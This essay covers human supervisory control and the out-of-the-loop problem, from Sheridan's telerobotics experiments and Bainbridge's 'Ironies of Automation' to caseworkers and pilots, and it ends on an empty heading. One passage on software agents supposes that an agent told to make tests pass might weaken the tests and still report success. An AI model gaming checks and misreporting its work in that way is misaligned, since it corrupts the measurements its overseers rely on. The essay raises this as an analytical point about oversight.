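# Human supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem, from telerobots to public officials

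## Control loops, automation and the people who watch them

In human supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it, and adjusts or overrides it from time to time. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators in power stations and chemical plants. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described supervisory control first for remotely controlled robots and later for industry in general. Its best-known weakness is the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who only watches tends to lose track of what the machine is doing and, over time, to lose the skill to do the work by hand, and so has trouble taking over when the machine fails.

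Researchers found the out-of-the-loop problem in cockpits and control rooms. Public agencies now give some staff a job that looks similar. A caseworker checks a computer's assessment of a benefits claim, or a police officer acts on a computer's alert, and the agency counts on that person to catch the computer's mistakes. Much of the vocabulary for discussing such jobs comes from control engineering, where a loop is an actual feedback path.

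### A heater and a thermostat

A control loop measures something, compares the measurement with a goal, acts on the difference and measures again. For example, if the occupant of a cold room wants 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 18, a controller finds the room two degrees short and switches the heater on. It keeps checking the temperature, switches the heater off at 20, and switches it on again when the room cools. Engineers call the goal the set point and the gap between goal and measurement the error. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, names the parts of the loop as sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the world, here through the heater). A system is closed loop when those parts form a cycle, and open loop when something breaks the cycle.

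The same heater on a timer is open loop. It runs from six to eight every morning whatever the temperature, so the room stays cold if someone leaves a window open and gets stuffy on a mild day. The timer does only as well as the guess of the person who set it. The thermostat compensates for the open window even though nobody foresaw it, which is the great attraction of feedback. FBSwiki lists drawbacks too, including instability and the passing of sensor noise into the system's behaviour. A closed loop also depends on good measurement. If the thermometer hangs directly above the radiator, the controller will leave the rest of the room cold even though every part is working.

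A person can do the controller's job. In *Lecture 1* of a university course on control systems, Peet uses the example of someone taking a shower. The bather feels the water and turns the knob one way if it is too cold and the other way if it is too hot. The bather turns the knob faster the further the water is from the right temperature, and overshoots by turning too fast. Peet calls this "human-in-the-loop control", and the phrase is literal here because there is no loop without the bather.

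If a valve holds the water temperature by itself, the bather picks a temperature and has nothing more to do unless the valve fails. A bather who adjusts the knob by hand also learns, without any special effort, how quickly the water responds and whether the boiler is working properly. Someone who only watches has to seek out that knowledge. Psychologists call it situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next.

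*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives one of the simplest cases of supervision. A lift's doors run automatically, but the operator presses the "door open" button on seeing a passenger about to step in as they close. Supervisors of such systems act intermittently more than continuously, and their work takes more thought than dexterity.

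They also distinguish a strict sense of supervisory control from a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer closes its own loop through sensors and effectors, responding to new information with only blanket authority from the supervisor. In the looser sense, it condenses a mass of data into a display, or expands a short command into many detailed actions and carries them out open loop. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because he or she sees and acts only through the computer. Similarly, an occupant who reads "20" on the heater's panel may not know whether the number comes from a thermometer or is just the setting.

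### What counts as a failure

Bainbridge (1983) wrote that the classic aim of automation is for devices and computers to take over the manual control, planning and problem solving that people used to do. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sets out three definitions of automation in use. The first is based on the technology's level of ability, the second covers any device that works without continuous input from an operator, and the third covers any function a machine performs that a person could conceivably perform. The third is the most useful for comparing a cockpit with an office because it covers both an autopilot and a program that ranks benefit claims.

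People remain in automated systems partly as a backup for when the automation fails or meets a situation nobody anticipated. An automation failure, in the broad sense relevant to this role, is any time the system stops, gives a wrong output, or operates in conditions its designers did not build it for.

The simplest way for automation to fail is to stop, as when the power goes out or a motor seizes. It can also produce wrong output. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Qantas flight 72, on which the aircraft's electronics sent some data under the wrong label. The computers then misread the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Automation can also meet conditions its designers did not foresee. The paper's example is a Boeing 737 MAX that lost cabin pressure when a door plug failed. A device opened the cockpit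 door automatically, as its designers intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

In the two fatal 737 MAX crashes, of Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, software called MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading and had no way to allow for sensor error. Boeing had fitted MCAS to push the nose down when the aircraft came close to a stall. It acted when the angle of attack was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time, repeating this while all three conditions held. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the same reading. It would have indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and anyone who knows how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was broken. But the pilots' instruments did not show that reading.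 Boeing's designers had expected crews to deal with an MCAS failure by following a standard checklist procedure, but the faulty sensor also set off many other alarms, which the crews were busy diagnosing when the nose began to drop. The revised software acts only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once per event.

Van Paassen and colleagues think it is fair to speak of automation failure even when every component met its specification, because operators care about what the automation does for them and see any loss of its support or any erroneous behaviour as a failure. Chiou is more doubtful. A failure is roughly performance that falls short of a widely accepted standard, but somebody has to set that standard (the organisation's own evaluators, a court, society at large?) and somebody has to decide whether "the system" includes the staff and their procedures.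 After an accident, the label "automation failure" leads investigators to examine the technology and "human performance" leads them to examine the operator's training, but neither leads them to an organisation that knew of the difficulty and did nothing. That is a good reason for care in assigning blame. It is less of a reason to narrow the term when the question is what a supervisor has to cope with, because the person on watch has to deal with the problem whoever is at fault.

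### Hits, misses and false alarms

Many automated systems pick out a few cases from a great many, such as a fault among normal readings, a wanted face in a crowd or a wrong claim among sound ones. A hit is a case that the system correctly flags. A miss is a case that it should have flagged but didn't. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case that it flags wrongly. The base rate is the share of all cases that the system is meant to flag, whether or not it does.

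Suppose an agency receives 1,000 benefit claims and 20 of them contain a serious error, a base rate of 2 per cent. The agency's computer flags 80 per cent of the faulty claims and 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Faulty claims | Sound claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (misses) | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The computer treats 947 of the 1,000 claims correctly, but three out of four of the claims it flags have nothing wrong with them. This is mostly because the base rate is low, with only 20 faulty claims in the 1,000. If 200 were faulty, the same error rates would produce 160 hits and 40 false alarms, and four flags in five would be right. A supervisor who knows only that a system is "95 per cent accurate" therefore knows very little about how far to believe any particular flag.

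A caseworker who sees only the 65 flagged files in the table can correct all 49 false alarms but none of the four misses, because those claims were not flagged.

The agency can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold at which the computer flags a claim. A lower threshold catches more faulty claims but troubles a larger number of honest claimants. There is no technically right setting. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, describes Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions meet their reporting duties. Suade tunes its model to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, but its research found that some users wanted the opposite, so it lets users adjust the tuning.

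### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation use three phrases to describe human involvement, but they disagree on what the phrases mean. "In the loop" usually means that the person takes part in each action or decision, and "on the loop" that the person watches and can step in. "Over the loop" usually means either the same as "on the loop" or a more remote role.

Baum and Laux (2026) draw the clearest distinction between being in the loop and on the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, they call the existing terms "vexingly ambiguous" and propose to define them by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Asking what happens if the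 person does nothing usually settles which term applies. If the computer must wait for approval, the person is in the loop, but if it allows a minute for a veto and then goes ahead, the person is on the loop. A judge who consults a risk score before deciding on parole is in the loop, because the score does not itself decide whether to release anyone. One person can hold both positions at once. In a self-driving car that asks before changing lanes but picks its own route, the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

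Baum and Laux offer this as a proposal and deliberately did not survey how others use the terms, which is often quite different. For aviation, Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, keeps "in the loop" for direct control of the machine, as when driving a manual car through stop-and-go traffic. In robotics, *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, applies "human-in-the-loop" to the whole field of robots under remote human control. That includes supervisory control, in which the person sets a goal and the robot works out the movements, and which Barshi would presumably not count. The Singapore framework uses both "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same supervisory role, while DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, an article for data-protection professionals, reserves "over" for governance of the system as a whole. The same article puts analysts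 who review fraud alerts on the loop, but by Baum and Laux's test they would be in it if no account is frozen until an analyst agrees.

The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it has three separate origins, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise grave actions. In machine learning, the person's responses were used to train the model further. A policy that promises a human in the loop may refer to any of these roles.

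In the operator's sense, "out of the loop" describes the condition of a person who no longer takes part in a process closely enough to know its state or to take it over well. Such a person can still be in the loop as Baum and Laux define it. For example, an official who signs two hundred files a day without opening them is out of the loop in the operator's sense, but is a gate, and so in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, if the computer must wait for each signature.

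### From data to decision in an office

When someone applies for housing benefit, the agency's computer might combine the answers on the form with records of wages, addresses and earlier claims, and a statistical model might then estimate the probability that the claim contains an error. A rule sends every claim scoring above 0.7 to a caseworker, who sees the score and perhaps a few reasons for it, then approves the claim, asks for documents or refuses it. Another program makes or stops the payment. A police alert can follow a similar path. Software compares a face on a camera with a list of wanted people and alerts an officer by phone if the similarity score is above some threshold. The officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Both officials see the case largely as a computer presents it, which is supervisory control in Sheridan and Hennessy's looser sense,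 and both have to notice when the computer is wrong. A theory developed for controlling machines might therefore apply to them, though how closely officials resemble operators is disputed. One difference is in the last step of the loop, measuring again, because the thermometer registers a mistake within minutes, while a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim gets no signal of the mistake if the claimant does not appeal.

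## Sheridan's account of telerobotics and supervisory control

Supervisory control began as a way to deal with delayed feedback. In the mid-1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material inside a sealed cell. The worker stood outside and moved one arm, the "master", and a second arm in the cell, the "slave", copied the movement. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the tapes and cables between the arms, and television gave the worker a view of the cell. The operator could then be any distance away, as Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*.

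Distance delayed communication between operators and remote machines. A signal takes five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back by relay satellite, according to Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*. An undersea vehicle can send signals back almost instantly through a cable, but the cable is heavy and drags in the water. Without a cable, the vehicle has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second in water, so the operator of a vehicle three kilometres away waits four seconds to see the effect of a command. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed putting a computer at the far end to make limited decisions on its own while a person at home base supervised it.

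### Move and wait

William Ferrell tested whether a delay would make remote handling impossible, as some researchers had supposed. For his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), which Sheridan advised, he used a simple mechanical hand that could move in two directions and grasp. Ferrell (1965), in a paper of the same title, reported that most operators found an effective strategy by themselves. In this strategy, which he called "move and wait", they made a short movement, stopped until the delayed picture showed the result, and then made the next movement. Each movement is open loop, because the operator gets no feedback while making it, and each wait closes the loop again.

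Operators kept to this pattern so consistently that Ferrell could use trials without delay to predict how long a task would take with one. The total time is roughly T = T₀ + N × d, where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits and d is the length of the delay. If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and the operator has to wait ten times, a 3-second delay raises the total to 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 seconds. If a computer at the far end can do the same work at the same speed on two commands, with one wait after each, the task takes 20 + 2 × 3 = 26 seconds. Doubling the delay raises the first total to 80 seconds and the second to only 32.

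Black found the same straight-line relation with a more capable arm, which had six independent movements. To create the delay, Black threaded one video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second played it back 3.5 seconds later, when the tape had travelled the 26.25 inches between them. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. The delay did the most harm during final positioning, which required the most precision.

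The benefit of supervision was harder to demonstrate. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had operators use knobs and switches to steer a pair of fingers on a computer screen, pick up a block and lower it into a slot. They could also use three automatic routines, which grasped and lifted the block, found the slot, and lowered and released the block. Two people tried the routines with a delay of 12.8 seconds. The average number of commands fell from 24.2 to 16.4 for one and from 30.3 to 20.5 for the other. But the first person took longer with the routines than by hand (286 seconds against 230), and the second took about the same time (207 against 210).

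The arithmetic above assumes that the machine works as fast as the person, but McCandlish's routines were slower. They stopped all motion before starting, and the simulated block responded so slowly that it sometimes drifted well out of position before it stopped. With no delay, the task took about 50% longer with the routines than without them. In the invented example, supervision saves eight waits, or 24 seconds, so it would be slower than direct control if the computer needed more than 44 seconds for the 20-second task. McCandlish had also told the operators to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry, so the experiment is a better test of effort than of speed. Both operators found the task much easier with the routines when the delay was long.

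### Why delayed force feedback is unstable

A master-slave arm can send back force as well as pictures. When the slave presses on something, motors push the master against the operator's hand, so the operator feels the contact. This is very helpful at short range, but it causes problems when the signal is delayed.

Suppose the delay is three seconds and the slave hits a wall. The operator feels nothing yet and keeps pushing. Three seconds later the motors drive the master back, and the operator's hand gives way. The slave follows the master's position, so it backs off too. The operator feels the loss of contact only after another delay. By then the slave has gone too far back, and the operator, still pushing on the master, moves it forward again. If each correction is 1.2 times as large as the error before it, an error of 1 centimetre becomes 1.2 centimetres the other way, then 1.44, and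 the arm swings more and more widely. The swings die away if each correction is half as large as the error. Weakening the force on the operator's hand can therefore steady the arm, but the operator then feels less of what the arm is touching.

A late picture does not have to cause this trouble, because the operator can hold still until it catches up, but a late force moves the hand that is giving the commands. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment had ruled out continuous force feedback to that hand under delay. He suggested briefly passing on only unexpected or large forces, while weakening or cutting off the hand's commands. According to D'Amore (2016), the first workable remedy in the research literature came from the theory of electrical transmission lines. It converts the signals into a wave form before sending them.

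Supervisory control avoids the problem by closing the force loop at the remote site, where a computer next to the arm senses contact, responds at once, and sends the operator a report. For operators who keep direct control, Sheridan describes a computer that predicts where the arm will go and draws it as a stick figure over the delayed picture. The operator can then make several moves before stopping to check.

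### Teleoperators, telerobots and telepresence

Sheridan defines a teleoperator as a machine that extends a person's senses and hands to a distant place. It has at least sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and a communication channel to the operator. A telerobot is a teleoperator that carries out tasks by itself for a time, following its orders and using its own sensors. A human supervisor sends it goals, constraints, plans and suggestions, and receives reports on progress and difficulties, as well as raw sensor data on request.

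Telepresence is the ideal that a display should give the operator information about the distant place so full and natural that the operator feels physically there. A stricter definition also requires the machine's hands to be as dexterous as the operator's own. Telepresence brings the operator closer to the work, whereas a telerobot lets the operator stand back from it. An operator with good telepresence and no automation has to stay at the task but is unlikely to lose track of it.

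Sheridan used "telerobotics" only for robots under supervisory control, and treated the two terms as mostly synonymous. But he added that in supervisory control the subordinate machine need not be remote, which is how an idea from space engineering came to apply to a pilot inside an aircraft. Niemeyer and colleagues later used "telerobotics" more broadly, for the whole range from direct control, in which the user moves the robot without automated help, to supervisory control.

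### Two computers and one supervisor

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to be involved. Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition requires the subordinate computer to close its own control loop, while their broad definition only requires it to digest data or expand commands.

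In Sheridan's account, the subordinate has at least two levels, each with its own computer. The "human-interactive" computer interprets the supervisor's commands, displays the state of the work and may give advice. The "task-interactive" computer runs the fast control loop that carries out the task. For an underwater vehicle, the human-interactive computer might be on the ship and accept the instruction to close a valve. The task-interactive computer, on the vehicle, would then measure the torque in the arm and turn the gripper until the valve is shut.

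One supervisor with one human-interactive computer can direct many task-interactive ones, which is a large part of the economic attraction. The supervisor's attention limits how many. Suppose each vehicle works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of the supervisor's time. Six vehicles would fill the whole twelve-minute cycle, so one that failed while the supervisor was busy with another would have to wait. With three vehicles, the supervisor would have half the cycle free to deal with surprises.

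Sheridan and Hennessy also point out that separating the layers is efficient in normal running, when each level can work out of sight of the others, but can make it very hard for the supervisor to work out the system's state when something goes wrong. If the computer uses an ability of the machinery that the supervisor does not know about, without an explanation, the supervisor will mistake the action for an error. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the system to give supervisors all the information they need for a decision and no more, in the clearest form, with alerts and some indication of what each course of action would lead to. This advice is sensible for decisions the designer can foresee, but harder to follow for failures like those of the 737 MAX, where nobody had expected the crew to need the reading that would have revealed the fault.

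### The supervisor's five steps

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps.

1. Plan what the system should do, including the smaller goals on the way to the main one.
2. Instruct the computer.
3. Monitor the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene when necessary, to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
5. Learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

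Three loops run inside this cycle at different speeds. The fastest stays within monitoring, as when an operator watches a temperature and adjusts a set point. A slower loop runs from intervening back to instructing, as when the operator stops a robot that has missed its target and gives it new instructions. The slowest runs from learning back to planning and might take weeks, as when a crew finds that one type of valve often jams and rewrites the procedure.

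In Ferrell and Sheridan's account, the human supervisor had to teach the computer as well as give it commands. With Superman, a computer-controlled arm at MIT, the operator could demonstrate a job once and have the computer repeat it elsewhere. To remove another nut, the operator placed the mechanical hand on it and signaled the computer. The computer shifted the stored movements to the new position, then turned the nut and pulled to test whether it was free, repeating these two steps until it came off.

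The division of work differs from one system to another. In a nuclear power station, equipment automatically triggers the main emergency measures when conditions become extreme. The operators take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening faults entirely by themselves. The supervisor's share tends to be whatever the designers could not specify in advance. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) quotes Sheridan as saying that engineers automate the parts of a job they understand and hope that the supervisor will cope with the rest.

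### The Superman experiments

Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's, built Superman to find out whether supervision had any advantage under good conditions, with no delay and a clear picture. Seven people took part, with at most three on any task. One was Brooks, who had over 200 hours of practice. Four had about 20 hours of training on average, and two had only three hours.

The six tasks came from underwater work. Participants fetched a tool from a rack, put it back, took off a nut, sorted 13 samples into two buckets, opened or closed a valve, and dug up artificial soil. They used four kinds of manual control. In the two master-slave modes, the arm copied the operator's hand, with or without force feedback. In the other two, a joystick or a set of switches controlled the arm's speed. Brooks and Sheridan compared each mode with supervisory control, using one camera view and then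 two, and recorded times and errors over 680 runs.

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control did better than every manual mode except master-slave control with force feedback, which was slightly faster but led to more errors. Untrained people benefited more from supervisory control than trained people did. Supervisory control also introduced a new error, in which participants sorting samples sometimes pressed the wrong button and sent a sample to the wrong bucket.

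The full 1979 report is less favourable to supervisory control. Master-slave control was faster at sorting samples and digging, even without force feedback. Brooks never ran separate supervised trials for the nut and the valve. He estimated the supervised time by adding the computer's fixed working time to the time people took to bring the hand to the right place. This is reasonable for a machine that always works at the same speed, but it leaves out anything that might go wrong when control passes from the person to the computer. Supervisory control's advantage over the joystick and the switches is more certain, since it appeared in every task.

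Brooks and Sheridan expected supervision to do even better with a delay, but they did not test this. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for supervisory control both without a delay and with a three-second delay. Their results and McCandlish's together suggest that the benefit depends a good deal on how well the automatic routines work.

The Superman participants also complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual runs, which Brooks had to break up with rests. They did not complain of either during the supervised runs, which had no breaks between them. Brooks noticed this only afterwards and had not designed the experiment to test it. The participants also issued a new command every few seconds or minutes, so the observation is little evidence of how someone would feel watching a reliable system through a whole night shift.

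### Trust

In the 1979 report, a supervisor's functions include planning, teaching, monitoring, correcting, and trusting subordinates to do as directed. A supervisor who checked every movement would save no effort. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that the operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. An operator who wrongly doubts a sound system will spend time checking its low-level functions, and past a certain point will prefer to do the job by hand. By the same reasoning, an operator who wrongly trusts a poor system will check it too little.

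They divide trust into two questions: whether the operator can predict what the system will do, and whether the result will be desirable. A pump that always fails at the same pressure is predictable, so an operator can work around it. Operators also judge the system's status reports separately from its performance. A machine may run well despite a faulty warning light, or run badly while every indicator shows green.

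Trust should become more accurate with experience, provided the system gives reasonable feedback. Sheridan and Hennessy expected newcomers to distrust a new system, but they also cited a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators let a computer do a task even though evidence in front of them showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. They also did not think that showing operators more of how a system works would always increase trust. This is not a reason to hide its workings, because operators who can see that a system is bad ought to trust it less.

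These arguments came from a two-day meeting of nine experts, who said that trust still needed a theory. Some earlier evidence is consistent with them. McCandlish noted that operators with automatic routines thought they only had to press switches, although they still had to judge times and distances. He suspected that the routines made people careless, but the difference in errors was not statistically significant.

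### The social costs Sheridan foresaw

In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), Sheridan also raises concerns about how supervisory control affects workers and society. The most obvious is unemployment, since one supervisor can replace several manual workers. Those who remain may have fewer colleagues to talk to, because they deal mostly with a computer, and they may feel cut off from the product. They may also lose their skills and the professional identity that went with them.

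Sheridan also worried that as systems grow larger and faster, one supervisor becomes responsible for more equipment and more serious mistakes. People who do not understand the computer may come to see it as mysterious and trust it more than they should. He feared that they would eventually give up responsibility, feeling that the machine was in charge and that they were contributing little.

None of the MIT experiments tested these warnings. Moving blocks in a laboratory for a few hours cannot show how twenty years in a control room affects someone's sense of responsibility. The fears also arise from different features of the work, so an employer could, for example, reduce isolation by keeping two people on a shift without making the computer any easier to understand.

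### Lift doors, autopilots and software agents

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is a lift operator who presses "door open" as a passenger steps in. The operator monitors and intervenes but plans almost nothing and teaches the machine nothing. If the doors close on a timer, the operator has no closed loop to supervise. The example makes sense as a limiting case, in which one human decision replaces one automatic action with another. If it were typical, anyone who pressed a button on an automatic machine would be a supervisory controller.

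An autopilot fits much better. When a pilot sets an altitude of 10,000 metres, the autopilot measures the height, compares it with the setting and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference, which meets the strict definition. A modern airliner also has the two computers, since the pilots enter the route into a flight management computer, which passes targets to the autopilot. All five steps are present, from planning the flight to learning from it. The definition is less clear when the pilot switches the autopilot off, because in many airliners a computer still turns stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The broad definition could therefore cover a pilot who is flying by hand, so the strict definition is more useful for studying people who fall out of the loop.

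A programmer in 2026 might direct four software agents, which are programs built on language models that accept a goal in ordinary language and work towards it by themselves. Asked to fix a fault, an agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. This is supervisory control in the strict sense, because the agent acts on new information under general authority. Files take the place of valves, and test results take the place of sensors. A program that drafted a single reply from a one-line instruction and then stopped would be working open loop, and would fit only the broad definition. If a coordinating agent divides the programmer's requests among other agents, it serves as the human-interactive computer and they serve as the task-interactive ones.

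The five steps also apply, but their timing changes. If each agent works for 30 minutes and then delivers changes that take 15 minutes to read, four agents produce 60 minutes of reading in every 45-minute cycle. The programmer will fall behind unless they skim or use fewer agents. Because an agent can make changes faster than a person can follow them, the programmer also tends to inspect finished work instead of monitoring it in progress. The fast inner loop, in which the supervisor makes small corrections along the way, may then disappear.

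Giving instructions has changed as well. McCandlish quoted a warning from the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov that the closer a machine's input language came to human language, the more work people would have to do to fit their requests to what the machine could handle. A programmer can now make the request in a sentence, and much of that work has moved to checking how the agent interpreted it. Superman's operator knew which movements a button would trigger, but an agent chooses its own steps. If told to make the tests pass, it might fix the fault or weaken the tests, and it could report success either way. Sheridan and Hennessy's distinction between a system's performance and its reports on that performance matters here, because an agent that can alter the tests can alter the measurement the programmer relies on.

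## Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how supervision might cause the loss of skill that Sheridan would warn about in 1992. Her five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is mainly about process industries such as chemicals, where a computer runs the plant and a person takes over in abnormal conditions. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what people would expect. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

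The argument has six premises, and you can accept some without the others. Two later papers help in judging them. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, compared the premises with real accidents. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), the safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker accept Bainbridge's ironies but question how engineers think about the people in their systems.

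### The tasks left over

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, as Sheridan had also observed. Bainbridge adds that this can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and that the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. A plant might run and shut down automatically but need someone to start it up and deal with faults.

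The tasks left to the operator need not be arbitrary, however, because designers can divide the work deliberately and build aids for the human part. Strauch describes systems that warn pilots of high ground, storms and other aircraft, and thinks they help to explain why flying has become safer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the country's last fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. Automation can therefore make a system safer overall even if it makes the remaining human tasks harder. But Strauch also found that designers had given operators new work by adding more functions than a normal training course could cover.

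Hollnagel and Dekker object to treating human variability as a defect. They argue that systems work largely because people fill the gap between the work designers imagine and the work as it is actually done. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before every operation to get a usable screen. If supervisors make such adjustments every day, they may get more practice than Bainbridge's argument assumes. Hollnagel and Dekker also point out that Bainbridge did not explicitly discuss the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. But her account of skill describes one way the rest of the work does change.

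### Taking over when something is wrong

An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that this requires more skill than average, and a lighter workload. In her account, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Operators who are out of practice may have to wait for feedback after each action, much as Ferrell's operators waited for a delayed picture. They also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction.

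Strauch's closest match to Bainbridge's argument is an accident on a cruise ship carrying 4,454 people. The captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then raised its steering limit to silence the alarms. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn sharply, the mate switched the system off and steered by hand, which made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge predicted such swings, but Strauch explains them mostly by what the mate did not know. A well-practised helmsman who was unaware of the settings might have been just as confused.

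Some takeovers are much less urgent. Bainbridge accepts that a process can shut itself down if this is simple and cheap, and that an operator with several minutes to spare can work out what is happening. Her premise is strongest for systems such as an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to stabilise. Accident reports are a poor guide to how often takeovers fail, because a pilot who disconnects a faulty autopilot and flies on normally is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

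### Skill, knowledge and the next generation

Bainbridge's third premise is that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when. This makes a formerly experienced operator inexperienced again. She states this as a general rule, but skills fade at different rates, and a thoroughly learned manual skill can survive months without practice.

Bainbridge also argues that people recall what they use often, and that operators develop knowledge of a plant only by applying it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises achieves little. This seems too strong if it means practice on the real plant, since a simulator also lets operators apply their knowledge and see the results, and can present more rare faults in a day than the plant would in years. Bainbridge recommends simulators herself, but they can include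 only faults that someone has thought of.

Strauch gives an example of simulator training falling short. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst in Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. For over 17 hours the controllers thought the cause was a column separation, a harmless break in the flow, and they twice started the pumps to close it. More than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped. The controllers' simulator sessions had become routine and had not prepared them for this. The supervisors they called in made the same mistake. Bainbridge had warned that supervisors who do not keep up their own knowledge cannot take over either.

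The fifth premise is that the next generation of supervisors could not be expected to have the skills of those in Bainbridge's time, who had mostly been manual operators and were "riding on their skills". She reports this as a concern and gives no data. The successors may not need the old skills, or may learn them in other ways, but neither possibility is reassuring if the employer still counts on these supervisors as the backup.

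Strauch adds that automation can hide a lack of skill. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations and passed each on the second attempt. On instrument approaches, he usually let the autopilot fly while he controlled the speed by hand, and he managed this in clear weather. On the night of the accident, he could not see outside. The autopilot held the correct path, but he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

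### Checking a computer that decides better

Finally, Bainbridge argues that if the rules for a decision can be fully specified, a computer can apply them faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. She concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

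However, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not cut a key can still see whether it opens a lock. A computer that decides better on average may still make mistakes that would be obvious to someone with other information, such as the 737 MAX software's response to a false sensor reading. Bainbridge's premise holds best where the person has the same data as the computer, less time, and no independent way to test the result.

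Strauch describes three landing accidents, in New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle and did not notice that the speed was wrong. In Amsterdam the speed fell to 107 knots, though the crew had selected 144. Any of these pilots could have read the speed from an instrument, so the accidents are evidence of poor attention more than of the impossible task. Bainbridge treats attention as a separate problem, citing experiments in which people could watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour.

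Strauch expects the ironies to remain unresolved. Nobody can yet guarantee a system without faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human backup, who will still have these weaknesses.

### Four kinds of loss

"Loss of skill" can mean four different things. Suppose a chemical plant has been automated for ten years. One operator has lost a manual skill and can no longer bring a temperature smoothly to a new level. Another can still do that but has lost a diagnostic skill and cannot work out why the pressure is rising. A third joined after automation and never learned either skill. A fourth still has both skills, but colleagues no longer respect the job because it looks like sitting and watching.

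Bainbridge thought a job that was both boring and very responsible was one of the worst kinds, and that workers reduced to monitoring might insist on high pay as the last sign of a status the work no longer justified. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. But she also cited evidence that automation does not have to make a job miserable. A preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues linked good health and low stress to a process that was easy to control, whether a person or adequate automation controlled it.

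Each kind of loss needs its own test. Researchers have to test the same people twice to show that a skill has decayed. To show that newcomers never acquired it, researchers have to compare them with people who trained before the automation arrived. A single test of the current staff can reveal poor performance without showing its cause.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

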